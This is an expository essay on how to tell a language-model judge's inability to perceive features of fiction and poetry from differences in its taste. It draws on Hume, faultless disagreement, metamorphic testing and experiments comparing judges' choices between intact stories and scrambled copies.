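# Telling incapacity from taste in language-model judges of fiction and poetry

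## What does a language-model judge of fiction and poetry do?

A language-model judge is a language model asked to score a text or choose the better of two. Such judges now grade large numbers of short stories and poems, mostly ones written by other language models. The main reason is that human readers of fiction are slow and good ones are expensive, while a laboratory comparing two versions of its model may need thousands of verdicts. Nik Khah and Bahreini observe in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) that laboratories increasingly use another model instead.

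Researchers can check a judge's verdict on arithmetic or computer code against the right answer. A story has no right answer, so Nik Khah and Bahreini ask whose taste the judge is applying. Their question assumes that the judge has read the story well enough to have an opinion of it. When a judge and a human reader disagree, the judge may have different standards or may have missed something in the story, and its verdict, a number or a letter, doesn't show which.

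### Scores and choices

A language-model judge can read a single text and score it with a number, which *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) calls direct assessment. It can also do pairwise comparison, in which it reads two texts that answer the same request and picks the better one.

The story-writing contest that the research group Epoch AI describes in *Lech Mazur Writing* has used both scores and pairwise comparisons. Each competing model writes 500 stories of roughly 400 to 500 words, and every story must include ten assigned elements, among them a character, an object, a setting and a tone. Until August 2025, a panel of seven language models answered sixteen questions about each story, and the published result was the mean score on a scale from 0 to 10. The contest then switched to comparing stories in pairs, using a statistical model to convert wins and losses into ratings.

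The switch changed what the numbers mean. A common way to get ratings out of pairs is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each writer $i$ a strength $r_i$ and sets the chance that $i$'s story beats $j$'s at

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}.$$

The formula uses only the difference between two strengths. Adding 100 to every strength would leave every prediction unchanged, so a rating measures a writer's standing relative to the competitors it met, not its absolute level. The Lech Mazur contest uses a closely related model, and Epoch AI points out that a competitor's rating there can change when others join or leave, even if its own stories stay the same. Epoch AI therefore stopped updating its copy of the old 0-to-10 table and did not mix those scores with the ratings.

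EQ-Bench's *Emotional Intelligence Benchmark for LLMs* describes an older judging test in which judges scored the work of 19 models on 36 narrow criteria. The test's makers called head-to-head comparison easier than scoring. That seems right, since a judge comparing two texts side by side doesn't have to apply the same scale consistently from one story to the next. But comparison is vulnerable to position preference, a judge's tendency to choose the text in one slot, first or second, regardless of what it says. To offset this, researchers commonly show each pair in both orders and average the results.

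### What the prompt contains

At its barest the prompt holds the writing request and the text or texts. Nik Khah and Bahreini stayed close to that minimum because some of their judges were base models, which have not had the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Their prompt begins "Here are two responses to the same writing prompt", gives the request and then the stories under the labels A and B, and breaks off in mid-sentence: "The more creative response is Response". The judge never writes an answer. The researchers read off the probability it gives to A and to B as the next token (a word or piece of a word), and take its preference for story A to be

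$$p_A = \frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{A})+P(\text{B})}.$$

A second version of the prompt asks about "better" in place of "creative".

Most prompts contain more than this. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* lists the usual additions as a reference answer to compare against, a few worked examples with the right choice marked, and a rubric (a written list of criteria). For *LitBench*, a benchmark of stories from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) wrote six templates by hand and kept whichever worked best for each family of models. One template tells the judge to compare imagery, tension, pattern, energy and insight, then give a brief reason and the letter of its choice. Three others tell it to predict which story would get more upvotes, or approving votes from Reddit users, which a judge could do well even if it had a low opinion of the winning story.

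Rubrics can run long. Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026), in *POLARIS*, a project that trains a small model to write long stories, compute a story's score as

$$S = P - N + B - D.$$

Here $P$ is the total for six merits, such as narrative arc, character depth and voice, up to a maximum of 100. $N$ is the total for ten kinds of fault, including incoherence, weak dialogue, predictability and overwrought language. It can reach 151, so a bad enough story scores below zero. $B$ and $D$, worth at most 8 points each, cover merits and faults not listed. The judge also has to support its scores with evidence from the text. A rubric this detailed sets many of the standards in advance, but it cannot ensure that the judge notices an incoherence in the story.

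### Prompted judges and reward models

A prompted judge gets its standards from its general training and from the words of the prompt. A reward model gets them from recorded human choices. To build one, Fein and colleagues took 43,827 pairs of Reddit stories, each with a winner by upvotes, and trained a model that reads one story at a time and outputs a single number $r$. Training pushes down the quantity

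$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with stories in place of writers, and the quantity is small when the winning story gets much the higher number.

Neither the training data nor the output of such a model includes the reasons one story won, so researchers have to test from outside whether it has learned to recognise wit or only length. When Fein and colleagues trained a model without first balancing the pairs for length, it strongly preferred the longer story in most cases.

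Some systems fall between the two kinds. In *Rewarding Creativity*, a project at the Chinese company Alibaba, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a judge on the choices of professional screenwriters but had it write an analysis of both stories before giving its verdict. The screenwriters had given verdicts on more than 4,000 pairs, without reasons. Another language model wrote the reasons, and the team kept them as examples for the judge to imitate only when that model made the same choice as the screenwriters in both orders of presentation. Those reasons may still differ from the screenwriters' own. Researchers call this kind of model a generative reward model. It is a language-model judge with extra training, which tends to bring its choices closer to those of the people who supplied the data.

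### Where the verdicts go

Language-model judges of creative writing are most visibly used in leaderboards. In the version of EQ-Bench's creative-writing leaderboard that Rajendhran and colleagues ran, every model responds to the same 32 writing prompts, and a language model compares the responses in pairs, choosing between the two each time.

Judges also filter stories. Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *STORYALIGN*, had a model write sixteen stories for each of about a hundred premises and used reward models to pick the one to keep. In a product that worked this way, readers would see only the story the judge picked.

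Training gives the verdicts the most power. In *POLARIS*, the writer produces five stories for a prompt and the judge scores each of them. After penalties for such things as repetition and missed length, every story $i$ has a reward $r_i$, which the training procedure compares with the mean $\mu$ and the spread $\sigma_r$ of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma_r}.$$

The procedure then adjusts the writer so that stories with a positive $A_i$ become more likely and stories with a negative one become less likely. Each group also includes a human-written story as a high standard for the writer to aim at. The cycle ran for 160 steps, and the judge cost about $60 in total. Features the judge scores highly become more common in the writer's prose, while flaws it cannot detect go unpenalized.

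The writer may also become better at writing than its judge. Li and colleagues trained judges of 7 to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count is a rough measure of a model's size, and a writer of 72 billion. Rajendhran and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the judge in training and then as the judge of a contest in which it also competed. It ranked the much smaller writer it had helped to train above itself. The researchers take this as evidence against self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour text by itself or by models like it. That is reasonable, although one would expect this judge to rate the writer highly, since the writer was trained to produce text it rates highly. A judge can write worse than the author it is judging and still judge well, just as plenty of good editors could not write a novel. But it becomes a problem if the better writer does things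 on the page that the judge cannot recognise.

### Why there is no answer key

Surge AI, which sells human evaluation and so has a stake in the matter, gives the example of an eight-line poem about the moon. Anyone can check that it is a poem, has eight lines and is about the moon, but a dreadful poem could pass all three checks. Fein and colleagues write that one prompt can inspire countless valid stories, and Li and colleagues call the notion of a single "ground truth" meaningless in creative writing. Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026), in their survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, advise against pursuing one general benchmark of narrative quality and prefer separate measures for individual attributes of a narrative.

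Fein and colleagues cite classic work in psychology in which expert readers largely agreed when ranking prose and poetry, which suggests that judgments of literary quality are not arbitrary. Researchers rely on this agreement when they use human ratings in place of an answer key.

Some researchers hire experts to provide the human judgments. For Hemingway-bench, Surge AI had screenwriters, poets, speechwriters and other practised writers make over 5,000 comparisons without knowing which model had written each piece. Other researchers recruit annotators and average their scores. In *LLM Review* (2026), nine people scored each story on the same five-part rubric as the judge, and their mean became the human score. The mean is convenient, but it cannot distinguish a story that all nine found middling from one that about half rated high and the rest rated low.

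Reader votes are the cheapest and noisiest source. Fein and colleagues used upvotes as a measure of quality, but first dropped stories with fewer than ten upvotes and pairs with close totals. They also kept only pairs in which the winner had appeared later than the loser, because older stories have had longer to gather votes. They concede that humour, timing and an author's reputation still affect the count. On arena-style sites, the kind Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* draws on, a person sees two models' answers to one prompt and votes for one or calls a tie. Surge AI objects that such voters often spend only a few seconds choosing, which favours prose that impresses at first glance.

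Occasionally, language models help produce the human reference. To build their benchmark, Xia and colleagues had four language models rank the candidate stories. Where the models broadly agreed, their majority vote set the ranking and people verified it. People ranked the stories themselves only where the models strongly disagreed. Comparing a judge with such a reference partly measures how well it agrees with other language-model judges.

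Each of these references records the choices of a particular group of readers, and groups differ in what they reward. A judge that disagrees with a reference disagrees with those readers, but this doesn't establish whether it has misread anything.

### One disagreement, two causes

Suppose a judge has to choose between two drafts of a sentence:

> The piano had stood locked since the funeral, and Ida dusted it every Sunday.

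> The piano had stood locked since the funeral, and every Sunday its keys wept silver under Ida's fingers.

A human reader prefers the plain draft, and the judge picks the one with the weeping keys. The judge may have recognized that nobody can play a locked piano, interpreted the music as something Ida imagines, and preferred the lyrical prose, as a competent human reader might. Or it may have picked up on the keys and the silver without connecting them to the lock. Its verdict would be the same either way. One way to probe further is to change "locked" to "open" in both drafts and ask again. The change removes either an absurdity or the whole point of the image, so it matters only to a judge that had made the connection. If the judge's preference doesn't change at all, an oversight is more likely, but one case proves little, because a strong enough preference for lyrical prose could outweigh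 the difference.

Taste is a reader's standards for what makes writing good, on which competent readers may differ. Discernment is the ability to perceive the features of a text that any such standards would apply to, such as the fact that the piano is locked or that a line has lost its metre. A discernment failure is a wrong verdict that comes from not perceiving something in the text, as opposed to valuing it differently. A signature is a pattern of verdicts that indicates a discernment failure under every defensible taste. Choosing the weeping keys is not a signature, because a sensible reader might choose them too.

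Five patterns are candidates:

- The judge fails to prefer an original to a damaged copy, a version that someone has made worse on purpose, for example by scrambling its words or flattening its rhythm.
- The judge misses a text's breach of its own rules, such as music from a piano that the story has locked.
- The judge rewards ornate prose or AI-typical style, the habits of wording, imagery and structure that recur in text by language models.
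- The judge misses plagiarism and cliché, and credits a borrowed or worn-out passage as if it were fresh.
- The judge changes its verdict when only the wording of the question changes.

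## When is a verdict wrong whatever one's taste?

The philosopher David Hume's 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste* retells a story from *Don Quixote* about two men who judged a cask of wine. One called it good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the other noticed a slight taste of iron instead. People laughed at both until someone emptied the cask and found an old key at the bottom, tied to a leather thong.

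The key shows that the wine had iron and leather in it, but not that iron spoils wine. A drinker who tasted the iron and enjoyed it would not be wrong. Hume thought that beauty belongs to the feelings of the person who perceives an object, not to the object. But he also thought that objects have qualities fitted to produce those feelings, and that a person can fail to detect them. He called the ability to detect them delicacy of taste, and defined it as having organs so fine that nothing escapes them and so exact that they perceive every ingredient. By that definition, neither taster's delicacy was perfect, since each missed what the other had found.

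Discernment is the part of Hume's delicacy that one can check. It requires only perceiving, while Hume also expected a delicate critic to feel delight or uneasiness at what he perceived. Hume wrote that whether a given critic has delicacy is a question of fact, not of sentiment, even if people may argue about it for a long time.

One can check a wine taster's verdict by emptying the cask. Hume proposed a different method for showing a bad critic of writing his error. It starts with a principle the critic accepts, illustrated by examples where he agrees that it holds. If one then proves that the principle also applies to the passage in which he noticed nothing, he must conclude that the fault lies in himself. The method is attractive because it relies on the critic's own standards, so nobody has to agree on taste first.

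Researchers can test a language-model judge by altering a text in a known way and checking whether the verdict reflects the change. Hume argued that strong flavours don't test a palate well, because a good palate has to pick out small ingredients in a mixture. Similarly, a judge that notices when someone has scrambled every word of a story has passed only an easy test.

Hume wanted a standard of taste as well as a test of perception. He argued that this standard is the joint verdict of critics who have delicacy, good sense and practice, have compared many works, and are free from prejudice. One can accept his account of the tasters without accepting that standard.

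### Disagreement without a mistake

The philosopher Max Kölbel, in *Faultless Disagreement* (2004), calls a disagreement faultless when one person believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. A fair test must not count either view in such a dispute as an error. In his example, Olivia thinks Matisse is a better artist than Picasso and Felicity thinks the reverse. Both have seen plenty of each artist's work and thought about it carefully, and each may hold exactly the view she ought to hold.

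There is a short argument that faultless disagreement is impossible. If Matisse is better, Felicity's belief is false, and if he isn't, Olivia's is, so one of them is mistaken. Some philosophers accept the argument and say that one of the women is wrong even if nobody can find out which. Others say that each is only reporting her own preference, so they don't really disagree. Kölbel prefers a relativism on which the same claim can be true from one perspective and false from another. Schafer (2011), in *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism*, argues that a realist can account for faultless disagreement.

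We can test judges without first settling which of the rival theories is right, as another of Kölbel's examples shows. Bob thinks Grace Kelly was prettier than the actress Mai Zetterling, and Paul disagrees. This disagreement could be faultless too, but suppose Bob has forgotten what Zetterling looked like. Then he may well be mistaken, and looking at her picture again could correct him. The theories differ over Olivia and Felicity, but as far as I can see they could all agree about Bob, because he was judging a face that wasn't Zetterling's.

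In *The Limits of Faultless Disagreement*, Baker (2014) imagines someone who ranks *Three Blind Mice* above Beethoven's Fifth Symphony. To him, the ranking does not seem faultless at all, even if it fits that person's own standard. Most people would agree with him, but he is condemning a taste, and a relativist could reject his verdict. A signature of incapacity has to be an error that even the relativist would count as one. This standard therefore does not count a judge as incapable if it perceives everything in a story but has dreadful taste.

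### What a difference of taste looks like

Readers can disagree widely without any of them being wrong. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) pooled five datasets in which people had rated stories by humans and by language models, covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers. The readers disagreed sharply about the machines' writing. Business students reading film synopses of about 80 words preferred the machine's text in 58% of comparisons. Creative-writing students reading comic stories preferred it in 23%, critics comparing GPT-4 with the novelist Patricio Pron in 13%, and literary experts comparing language models with stories from *The New Yorker* in 2%.

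To explain the spread, Marco and colleagues measured 17 features of every story, among them sentence length, readability, variety of vocabulary, spread of topics and changes of mood. They pictured a reader $j$ as adding up the features $x_f$ of a story $x$, each with a personal weight:

$$U_j(x) = \sum_f w_{jf}\,x_f, \qquad w_{jf} \ge 0.$$

They estimated the weights indirectly. For each reader, they took pairs of stories the reader had rated differently, subtracted one story's features from the other's, and trained a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) to predict the preferred story from the differences. They used the forest's reliance on each feature as a proxy for its weight. A clustering procedure then sorted the readers into two groups without any information about who was an expert.

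One group, mostly lay readers, was surface-focused, and their choices were best predicted by sentence structure, vocabulary and readability. The other group, mostly critics and professional writers, was holistic, and their choices depended more on the range of themes, sentence rhythm, the variety of rhetorical devices and how feeling changed over the story. The creative-writing students fell into both groups. A surface-focused reader and a holistic reader could rank the same two stories in opposite orders without either having missed anything.

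A reader would get a low weight for rhetorical variety whether they didn't care about it or couldn't see it, so the profiles may mix taste with discernment. The lay readers and the critics also rated different stories on different scales, which may account for part of the gap between the two groups.

The weighted sum is still useful for seeing what an error beyond taste would be. Suppose story $x$ has at least as much of every feature as story $y$. Then

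$$U_j(x) - U_j(y) = \sum_f w_{jf}(x_f - y_f) \ge 0$$

for every reader, because no weight is negative. A reader who kept preferring $y$ would fit none of the tastes that the formula allows. Unfortunately the formula is too strict about real features. The stories that critics favoured had a less positive mood and less similarity between neighbouring sentences than the machines' stories, so more of a feature isn't always better. The argument needs a difference that no relevant standard could count in the wrong direction.

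### The argument step by step

Here is the argument in full:

1. A judge's verdict depends on what it perceives in a text, on the standards it applies to what it perceives, and on outside influences such as chance and position preference.
2. For some sets of texts there is a pattern of verdicts that no coherent set of standards, applied to the question asked by someone who had perceived the texts, would produce.
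3. The judge produces that pattern, and the design of the test rules out the outside influences.
4. So the judge either failed to perceive something in the texts or perceived it and failed to use it.

The second premise can be true only if "coherent" excludes some sets of standards. Otherwise, one could defend any list of verdicts by inventing a taste for exactly those texts. A coherent set of standards can be stated without naming particular texts, and it treats the same feature alike wherever it occurs, unless there is a reason in the texts to treat it differently.

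Suppose we give a judge twenty detective stories in which the detective identifies the killer from a clue planted early on. We pair each story with a copy that lacks only the clue, and ask which version plays fairer with the reader. Someone who reads detective stories for the atmosphere may not care about clues, but can still answer the question. If the judge picks the copy about half the time, and praises it for a carefully planted clue it doesn't contain, a preference for atmosphere can't explain the answers.

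A judge that gives a bad verdict on a story with a missing clue may have failed to notice the gap, or may have noticed it and lost track of it before reaching a verdict. Only the first is a discernment failure in the strict sense. Someone who only uses the scores gets the same bad verdict either way, but someone trying to repair the judge would want to know which happened.

### Can some taste defend anything?

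If people have sincerely enjoyed scrambled text, it is hard to see how preferring a scrambled copy could be an error under every taste. In 1920 the Dadaist Tristan Tzara gave instructions for making a poem by cutting a newspaper article into words, shaking them in a bag and copying them out in the order they come out. William Burroughs later cut up and rearranged pages of prose. Other writers are bad on purpose. Two hoaxers wrote the poems of Ern Malley to be worthless, and the poems still have admirers. Hume thought that Ariosto pleased readers in spite of his incoherent stories, but conceded that if such things do please, "they cannot be faults".

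In *Technologies of Literature*, Barbour, Gelder and Sumner (2025) argue that literary judgment depends on social and institutional circumstances, and that language models make judgments that may look unfamiliar to critics who use traditional methods. On this view, a critic who calls a model's verdict a failure may only be enforcing the habits of an institution.

One reply is to assess the verdict against the specific question the judge was asked. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), whose system *SANE* writes tests for language-model judges, note that adding relevant detail to a summary should lower its score for concision but may raise its score for coverage. Likewise, scrambling a text may improve it as an entry in a Dada poetry contest but can hardly make it tell a story more clearly. If the question is only which version is "better", a preference for the scrambled one could more easily reflect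 a taste like Tzara's, so the test is weaker evidence of incapacity.

Another test, from Hume, is to hold the judge to the reasons it gives. A judge that prefers the scrambled copy and explains that it enjoys the jarring word combinations is expressing a taste, but if it praises the copy's smooth narrative flow, its reason is false of the text. The reasons a language model writes may not be what produced its choice, so the test needs some care. It also can't be applied to a judge that outputs only a letter or a number.

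The most general way to tell incapacity from taste is to test a judge on many items. Suppose the judge compares forty stories with scrambled copies, seeing each pair in both orders. A conventional reader will choose close to forty originals and a devoted Dadaist close to none. The Dadaist must also perceive the difference, since nobody could avoid the originals that reliably otherwise. A result near the middle is suspicious, because a judge tossing a coin would choose between 14 and 26 originals about 96% of the time.

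A mixed taste, such as one that favors disorder in dream stories and order in the rest, could also produce a result in the middle. But then the choices should vary with some feature of the texts, which researchers can look for. A reader who found both versions equally good could say so if the test allowed ties. This also answers much of the worry about unfamiliar judgments. A machine's standards can be very strange and still count as taste, provided they depend consistently on something in the text and bear on the question.

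### Testing without an answer key

Software engineers had to test programs without knowing the right answers long before language models were asked to judge poems. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, nobody can easily check that the route is the shortest. But if the connections run both ways, the shortest distance from $x$ to $y$ must equal the shortest distance from $y$ to $x$. In the example, a faulty program reports a plausible distance of 34, and running it again with the endpoints swapped exposes the fault, even though the tester doesn't know the right distance.

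Engineers call a rule of this kind a metamorphic relation. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as an implication,

$$R_i(x_1,\dots,x_n) \Rightarrow R_o\big(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n)\big),$$

where $f$ is the system under test. If the inputs stand in the relation $R_i$, the outputs should stand in the relation $R_o$.

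Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied two types of metamorphic test to language software through a toolkit called CheckList. An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't affect the output, such as replacing one city with another in a tweet about an airline. A directional expectation test makes a change with a known effect. For example, adding "You are lame." to such a tweet shouldn't make its sentiment more positive, and they counted a rise of more than 0.1 as a failure. Neither test required labeled tweets. Google's commercial sentiment model failed 34.6% of the tests that added a negative phrase and 20.8% of those that switched a location.

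Both types carry over to judges of fiction. Let $s(x)$ be a judge's score for text $x$ under a fixed question. For choices between two texts, let $P(x,y)$ be the probability that the judge picks $x$ when $x$ comes first and $y$ second. Averaging over the two orders gives its preference for $x$:

$$\bar p(x,y) = \tfrac12\big[P(x,y) + 1 - P(y,x)\big].$$

A judge that always picks whichever text comes first gets exactly ½.

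In a direction test, researchers apply a change $d$ that makes the text worse in a respect the question asks about. The judge passes if

$$s(x) - s(d(x)) \ge \delta \quad\text{or, for pairs,}\quad \bar p(x,d(x)) \ge \tfrac12 + \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a positive margin, large enough that chance variation between runs is unlikely to produce it. In an invariance test they apply a change $g$ that has no bearing on the question, and the judge passes if

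$$|s(x) - s(g(x))| \le \varepsilon \quad\text{or}\quad |\bar p(x,y) - \bar p(g(x),g(y))| \le \varepsilon,$$

with $\varepsilon$ a small allowance for noise. The change can also be to the prompt, in which case the texts stay the same and researchers compare the preferences under two wordings of the question. For the order of presentation they compare $P(x,y)$ with $1-P(y,x)$ before averaging, since the average would hide the effect. Changes to the prompt are often the safer choice with poetry, because many critics hold that a poem cannot be paraphrased without loss, and few rewordings of one are clearly irrelevant.

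The margin $\delta$ matters because only a direction test that requires the verdict to move can catch a judge that isn't responding to the text at all. The CheckList test required only that sentiment not rise, and Ludwick and Hsiao use a similar rule, under which adding toxic language must not lower a toxicity score by more than the allowance for noise. A judge that gave every text a 7 would pass any test of that form, as well as every invariance test on scores.

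A direction test checks whether a judge's verdict moves the right way when the text changes. It can show whether the judge prefers an original to a damaged copy, or notices that a story has broken its own rules. It also works for cliché and plagiarism, provided the question asks the judge to value originality. An invariance test checks whether the verdict stays the same when it should, for example when the question is reworded. Neither test can show that a liking for ornate prose is wrong without further argument, because readers disagree about which way the verdict should move.

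Passing a metamorphic test proves little by itself. *Gimitest* (2026), a tool for testing systems trained by trial and error, describes metamorphic relations as necessary but not sufficient for correctness. A route-finder, for example, could return the same wrong distance in both directions. Failure is stronger evidence but isn't conclusive, because the relation may not apply to the input. In a network with one-way streets, swapping the endpoints can correctly change the distance. *Bug or not Bug?* (2023) is about distinguishing such cases from real faults. The problem is common with language. Cho and colleagues inspected 937 violations by hand and found that only about 60% were real faults.

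Ludwick and Hsiao break the validity of a test case into three conditions. For a test that breaks the metre of a poem, they would come out like this:

- The change suits the question. Metre bears on which poem has the better rhythm, and hardly on which is easier to follow.
- The altered text contains the change. A model told to break the metre may return lines that still scan.
- The expected effect holds for this text. A stumble in the rhythm might improve a poem about a man falling downstairs.

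In the paper's own trial, on judges of qualities such as coherence and toxicity, 81% of the proposed changes suited the criterion. Of the cases built from those changes, 71% contained the intended change, and nearly all of these showed the expected effect. Overall, 57% of the potential cases were valid. A panel of three runs of GPT-5.2 made these decisions. That seems reasonable for toxicity but riskier for metre, since a model that can't detect a break in metre can't confirm that a test case contains one.

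Tests that survive such checks can be informative. Ludwick and Hsiao ranked eleven models by how often each passed tests of judging whether a summary is faithful to its source. The ranking agreed closely with one based on human labels, with a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A ranking from a fixed library of generic tests had a correlation of only 0.10. People can check a summary's faithfulness against its source but have no such check for literary quality, so the result supports the method more than it supports any particular test of taste.

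### Not noticing and not minding

Hume described a reader who "pardons twenty absurdities and defects for one elevated or pathetic stroke", and he thought such preferences innocent. This reader would fail many direction tests. He might see the contradiction in the locked piano whose keys weep silver at once and forgive it for the image, and his verdict would then match that of a reader who had forgotten the lock.

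Adding more contradictions to a text can separate a reader who forgives them from one who doesn't perceive them. If researchers add a second contradiction, then a fifth and a tenth, the forgiving reader should eventually reach his limit and change his verdict, while the other has no reason to change his at any number. But ten contradictions are easier to notice than one, so a late change could also come from a reader who perceives contradictions only when there are many.

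It is more direct to ask the judge, after its verdict, whether anything in the story contradicts anything else. If it cannot find the lock even then, it is fair to conclude that it missed it. If it can, we still don't know whether it noticed the lock while judging, since the question may have prompted it to look again. Hume described people like this, who have only a faint perception of beauty when left to themselves but enjoy any fine stroke that someone points out to them.

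So the researchers should point out the lock and ask for the verdict again. A judge that changes its choice probably hadn't noticed the problem, and one that keeps its choice may not mind it. But language models tend to go along with whatever a user suggests, and the second verdict might change only for that reason. As a control, the researchers can point out a contradiction that isn't in the story. If the judge changes its verdict just as readily for the invented fault, its change of mind over the piano isn't evidence that it had missed the lock.

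## Can the judge tell a story or poem from a deliberately damaged copy?

Teachers tested human readers on damaged poems long before anyone tested language models this way. In 1921 the professors Allan Abbott and Marion Rex Trabue published *Exercises in Judging Poetry* through Teachers College at Columbia University. They printed each poem or stanza with versions they had deliberately spoiled, and asked students to mark the best one. Holmes (1957), in *The construction and evaluation of a test of the appreciation of poetry*, describes the test as containing three parodies of each of thirteen selections.

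*A Question of Standards*, an unsigned article in a Harvard student newspaper in January 1925, gives an example of a damaged copy of Carl Sandburg's "Fog". In the original, the fog comes "on little cat feet" and sits looking over the harbour. In the damaged copy, the speaker fondly asks who sends the fog, and Echo answers that it is "the same all-seeing Eye" that sends the cat.

People found the test hard. Ninety university seniors in Michigan, all preparing to teach English, each worked through thirteen sets. Together they chose a spoiled version 547 times out of 1,170, so they were right about 53% of the time, where guessing would give 25%.

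Rigg's *Measuring the Ability to Judge Poetry* later used forty pairs, each a passage by a recognized poet and a parody of it. One pair sets Byron's "She walks in beauty like the night" against "My love is very beautiful, as beautiful as night". Guessing would give a score of 20. On the two forms of the test, the median high-school pupil scored 20.4 and 21.3, the median undergraduate 25.5 and 26.1, and the median expert 36.7 and 35.6. Experts had also vetted the pairs, which explains part of their lead.

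The median pupil scored at about chance, but the pupils can't all have been guessing. If they had been, their scores on one form would not have predicted their scores on the other, and the two had a correlation of 0.72. Some pupils must have preferred the originals fairly consistently, while others could probably tell the versions apart but preferred the parodies.

Understanding poems may not be enough to judge them well either. In *Measuring students' appreciation of poetry* (1977), Sanderson gave 95 pupils twelve poems, each with an inferior imitation, and found no significant correlation between their scores and their silent reading ability. But Holmes cites an earlier researcher who found a fairly high correlation between understanding literary passages and judging poetry, so the human evidence is mixed.

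The Harvard article objected that Abbott and Trabue were only measuring education. A student of 1850, asked for the best version by the standards of the day, would probably not have picked Sandburg's short unrhymed poem: "Other times, other criteria." Holmes complained, more practically, that some of Rigg's passages would "ring a bell" with anyone well read, which made the test partly one of memory. In a similar test of prose, readers could identify the deliberately bad paragraphs by their grammar. All of these problems also arise when the reader is a language model.

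### Stories with their words scrambled

Nik Khah and Bahreini wanted to know whether training gives a judge a taste for predictable writing, but first they had to establish that their judges could judge at all. Their seven judges were open models with 7 billion parameters each, four from the OLMo-2 family and three from the Zephyr family. Each was a checkpoint, a copy that the developers had released from one stage of training. Both families start with a base model, which learns first to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) and then from pairs of answers ranked by preference (direct preference optimization, or DPO). OLMo-2 has one more stage, which rewards the model for getting checkable tasks right.

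For each of ten story prompts, such as one about the last phone call ever made, the researchers took six stories and paired each of them with three ruins:

- a shuffled copy, with the story's own words in random order
- a stub, which was the story's first sentence alone
- an off-prompt story, undamaged but written for a different prompt.

Each judge therefore saw 60 pairs of each kind, in both orders. To pass, it had to prefer the intact story in at least 80% of the shuffled pairs, and the lower end of the 95% Wilson confidence interval had to be above 50%. The second condition is redundant here, because a judge that gets 48 of 60 right, the minimum for the first condition, already has an interval that starts at about 68%.

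This is how often each judge preferred the intact story to its shuffled copy:

| Stage of training | OLMo-2, asked "more creative" | OLMo-2, asked "better" | Zephyr, asked "more creative" | Zephyr, asked "better" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 95% | 100% | 88% | 97% |
| SFT | 47% | 97% | 13% | 88% |
| DPO | 47% | 98% | 40% | 98% |
| Final | 48% | 98% | – | – |

Every judge passes when asked which text is "better". When asked which is more "creative", both base models pass, but every trained judge fails. Zephyr's SFT judge chooses the copy with scrambled words 87% of the time.

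Nik Khah and Bahreini wrote down the pass rule before running the check. But they had already seen in a pilot that "better" worked where "creative" failed, so they made "better" the official question. The result for "better" is still informative, but it shouldn't count as a successful prediction.

They also checked whether something other than the word explained the results. Putting the question in the chat format that each SFT judge had seen in training made little difference. Under "creative", the OLMo-2 judge went from 47% to 40% and the Zephyr judge from 13% to 7%. A coding error had also produced the phrase "The more better response is Response". With the grammar corrected, the two SFT judges chose the intact story in 95% and 97% of pairs, so the error was not the reason they did well with "better".

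### Seeing the damage and not using it

The trained judges can tell a story from word salad, even though they judge the two badly when asked about creativity. The same checkpoints, given the same texts, nearly always picked the story when the question contained a different word. When asked about creativity, they either detect the damage and reach a bad verdict anyway or don't use their ability to detect it, so this is not a discernment failure in the strict sense.

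Zephyr's SFT judge is the clearest case. It chose the damaged story in 52 of 60 pairs, too often to have been guessing. It was also answering the question, since the letters A and B got 99% of its next-token probability. The judge seems to be applying a standard, though a terrible one: Nik Khah and Bahreini think it takes "creative" to mean "unusual", whether or not the text is any good.

The three trained OLMo-2 judges are harder to defend. They mostly answered A in both orders, which is position preference, and after averaging the two orders, they favored the intact story about half the time. Zephyr's DPO judge favored the intact story in 24 of 60 pairs, which is also within the range expected by chance. Because the test didn't allow ties, these results could reflect a taste that values a story and its scrambled words equally, but the gain in strangeness would have to offset the loss of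 sense almost exactly in story after story.

A judge can have information that its verdict doesn't reflect. For instance, Zou and Xu (2026), in *Calibrated Surprise*, separated all 20 literary originals from degraded versions using only the probabilities a 7-billion-parameter model gave to the words, without asking it for an opinion.

For the same reason, passing the shuffled test is only weak evidence of a model's ability to judge writing. A language model learns to predict the next word, and in a scrambled story almost every next word is improbable. The base models passed without any training in following instructions, and they only had to detect that one text was not English.

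The failure under "creative" may also be a poor guide to ordinary use, where nobody submits word salad. Nik Khah and Bahreini also gave Zephyr's SFT judge pairs of real stories under the same question, and they present two of its choices as illustrations. In one, it sensibly preferred a story about a silver pitcher to one that repeated its own prompt and broke off in mid-sentence. In the other, it preferred a story that ended with a stray "Word count: 153" to one that didn't. These choices suggest that the judge was not simply malfunctioning, but two hand-picked cases can't establish how well it judges real stories.

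The other two kinds of ruin gave less informative results. Every judge preferred the whole story to its first sentence at least 95% of the time, but a judge that simply favored longer texts would do the same. On the off-prompt pairs, the judges chose the story that fitted the prompt only 50% to 70% of the time when asked which response was better, so none of them reliably penalized a story for answering the wrong request.

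Missing the prompt is a different kind of fault, because nothing is wrong with an off-prompt story as a story. A judge that ignored the prompt and chose the better piece of fiction would get about half of these pairs "right", and so would a judge that never noticed the mismatch. Asking "Which is better?" can't distinguish these two explanations, but asking "Which story does what the prompt asked?" would rule out the first.

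### Damage to style

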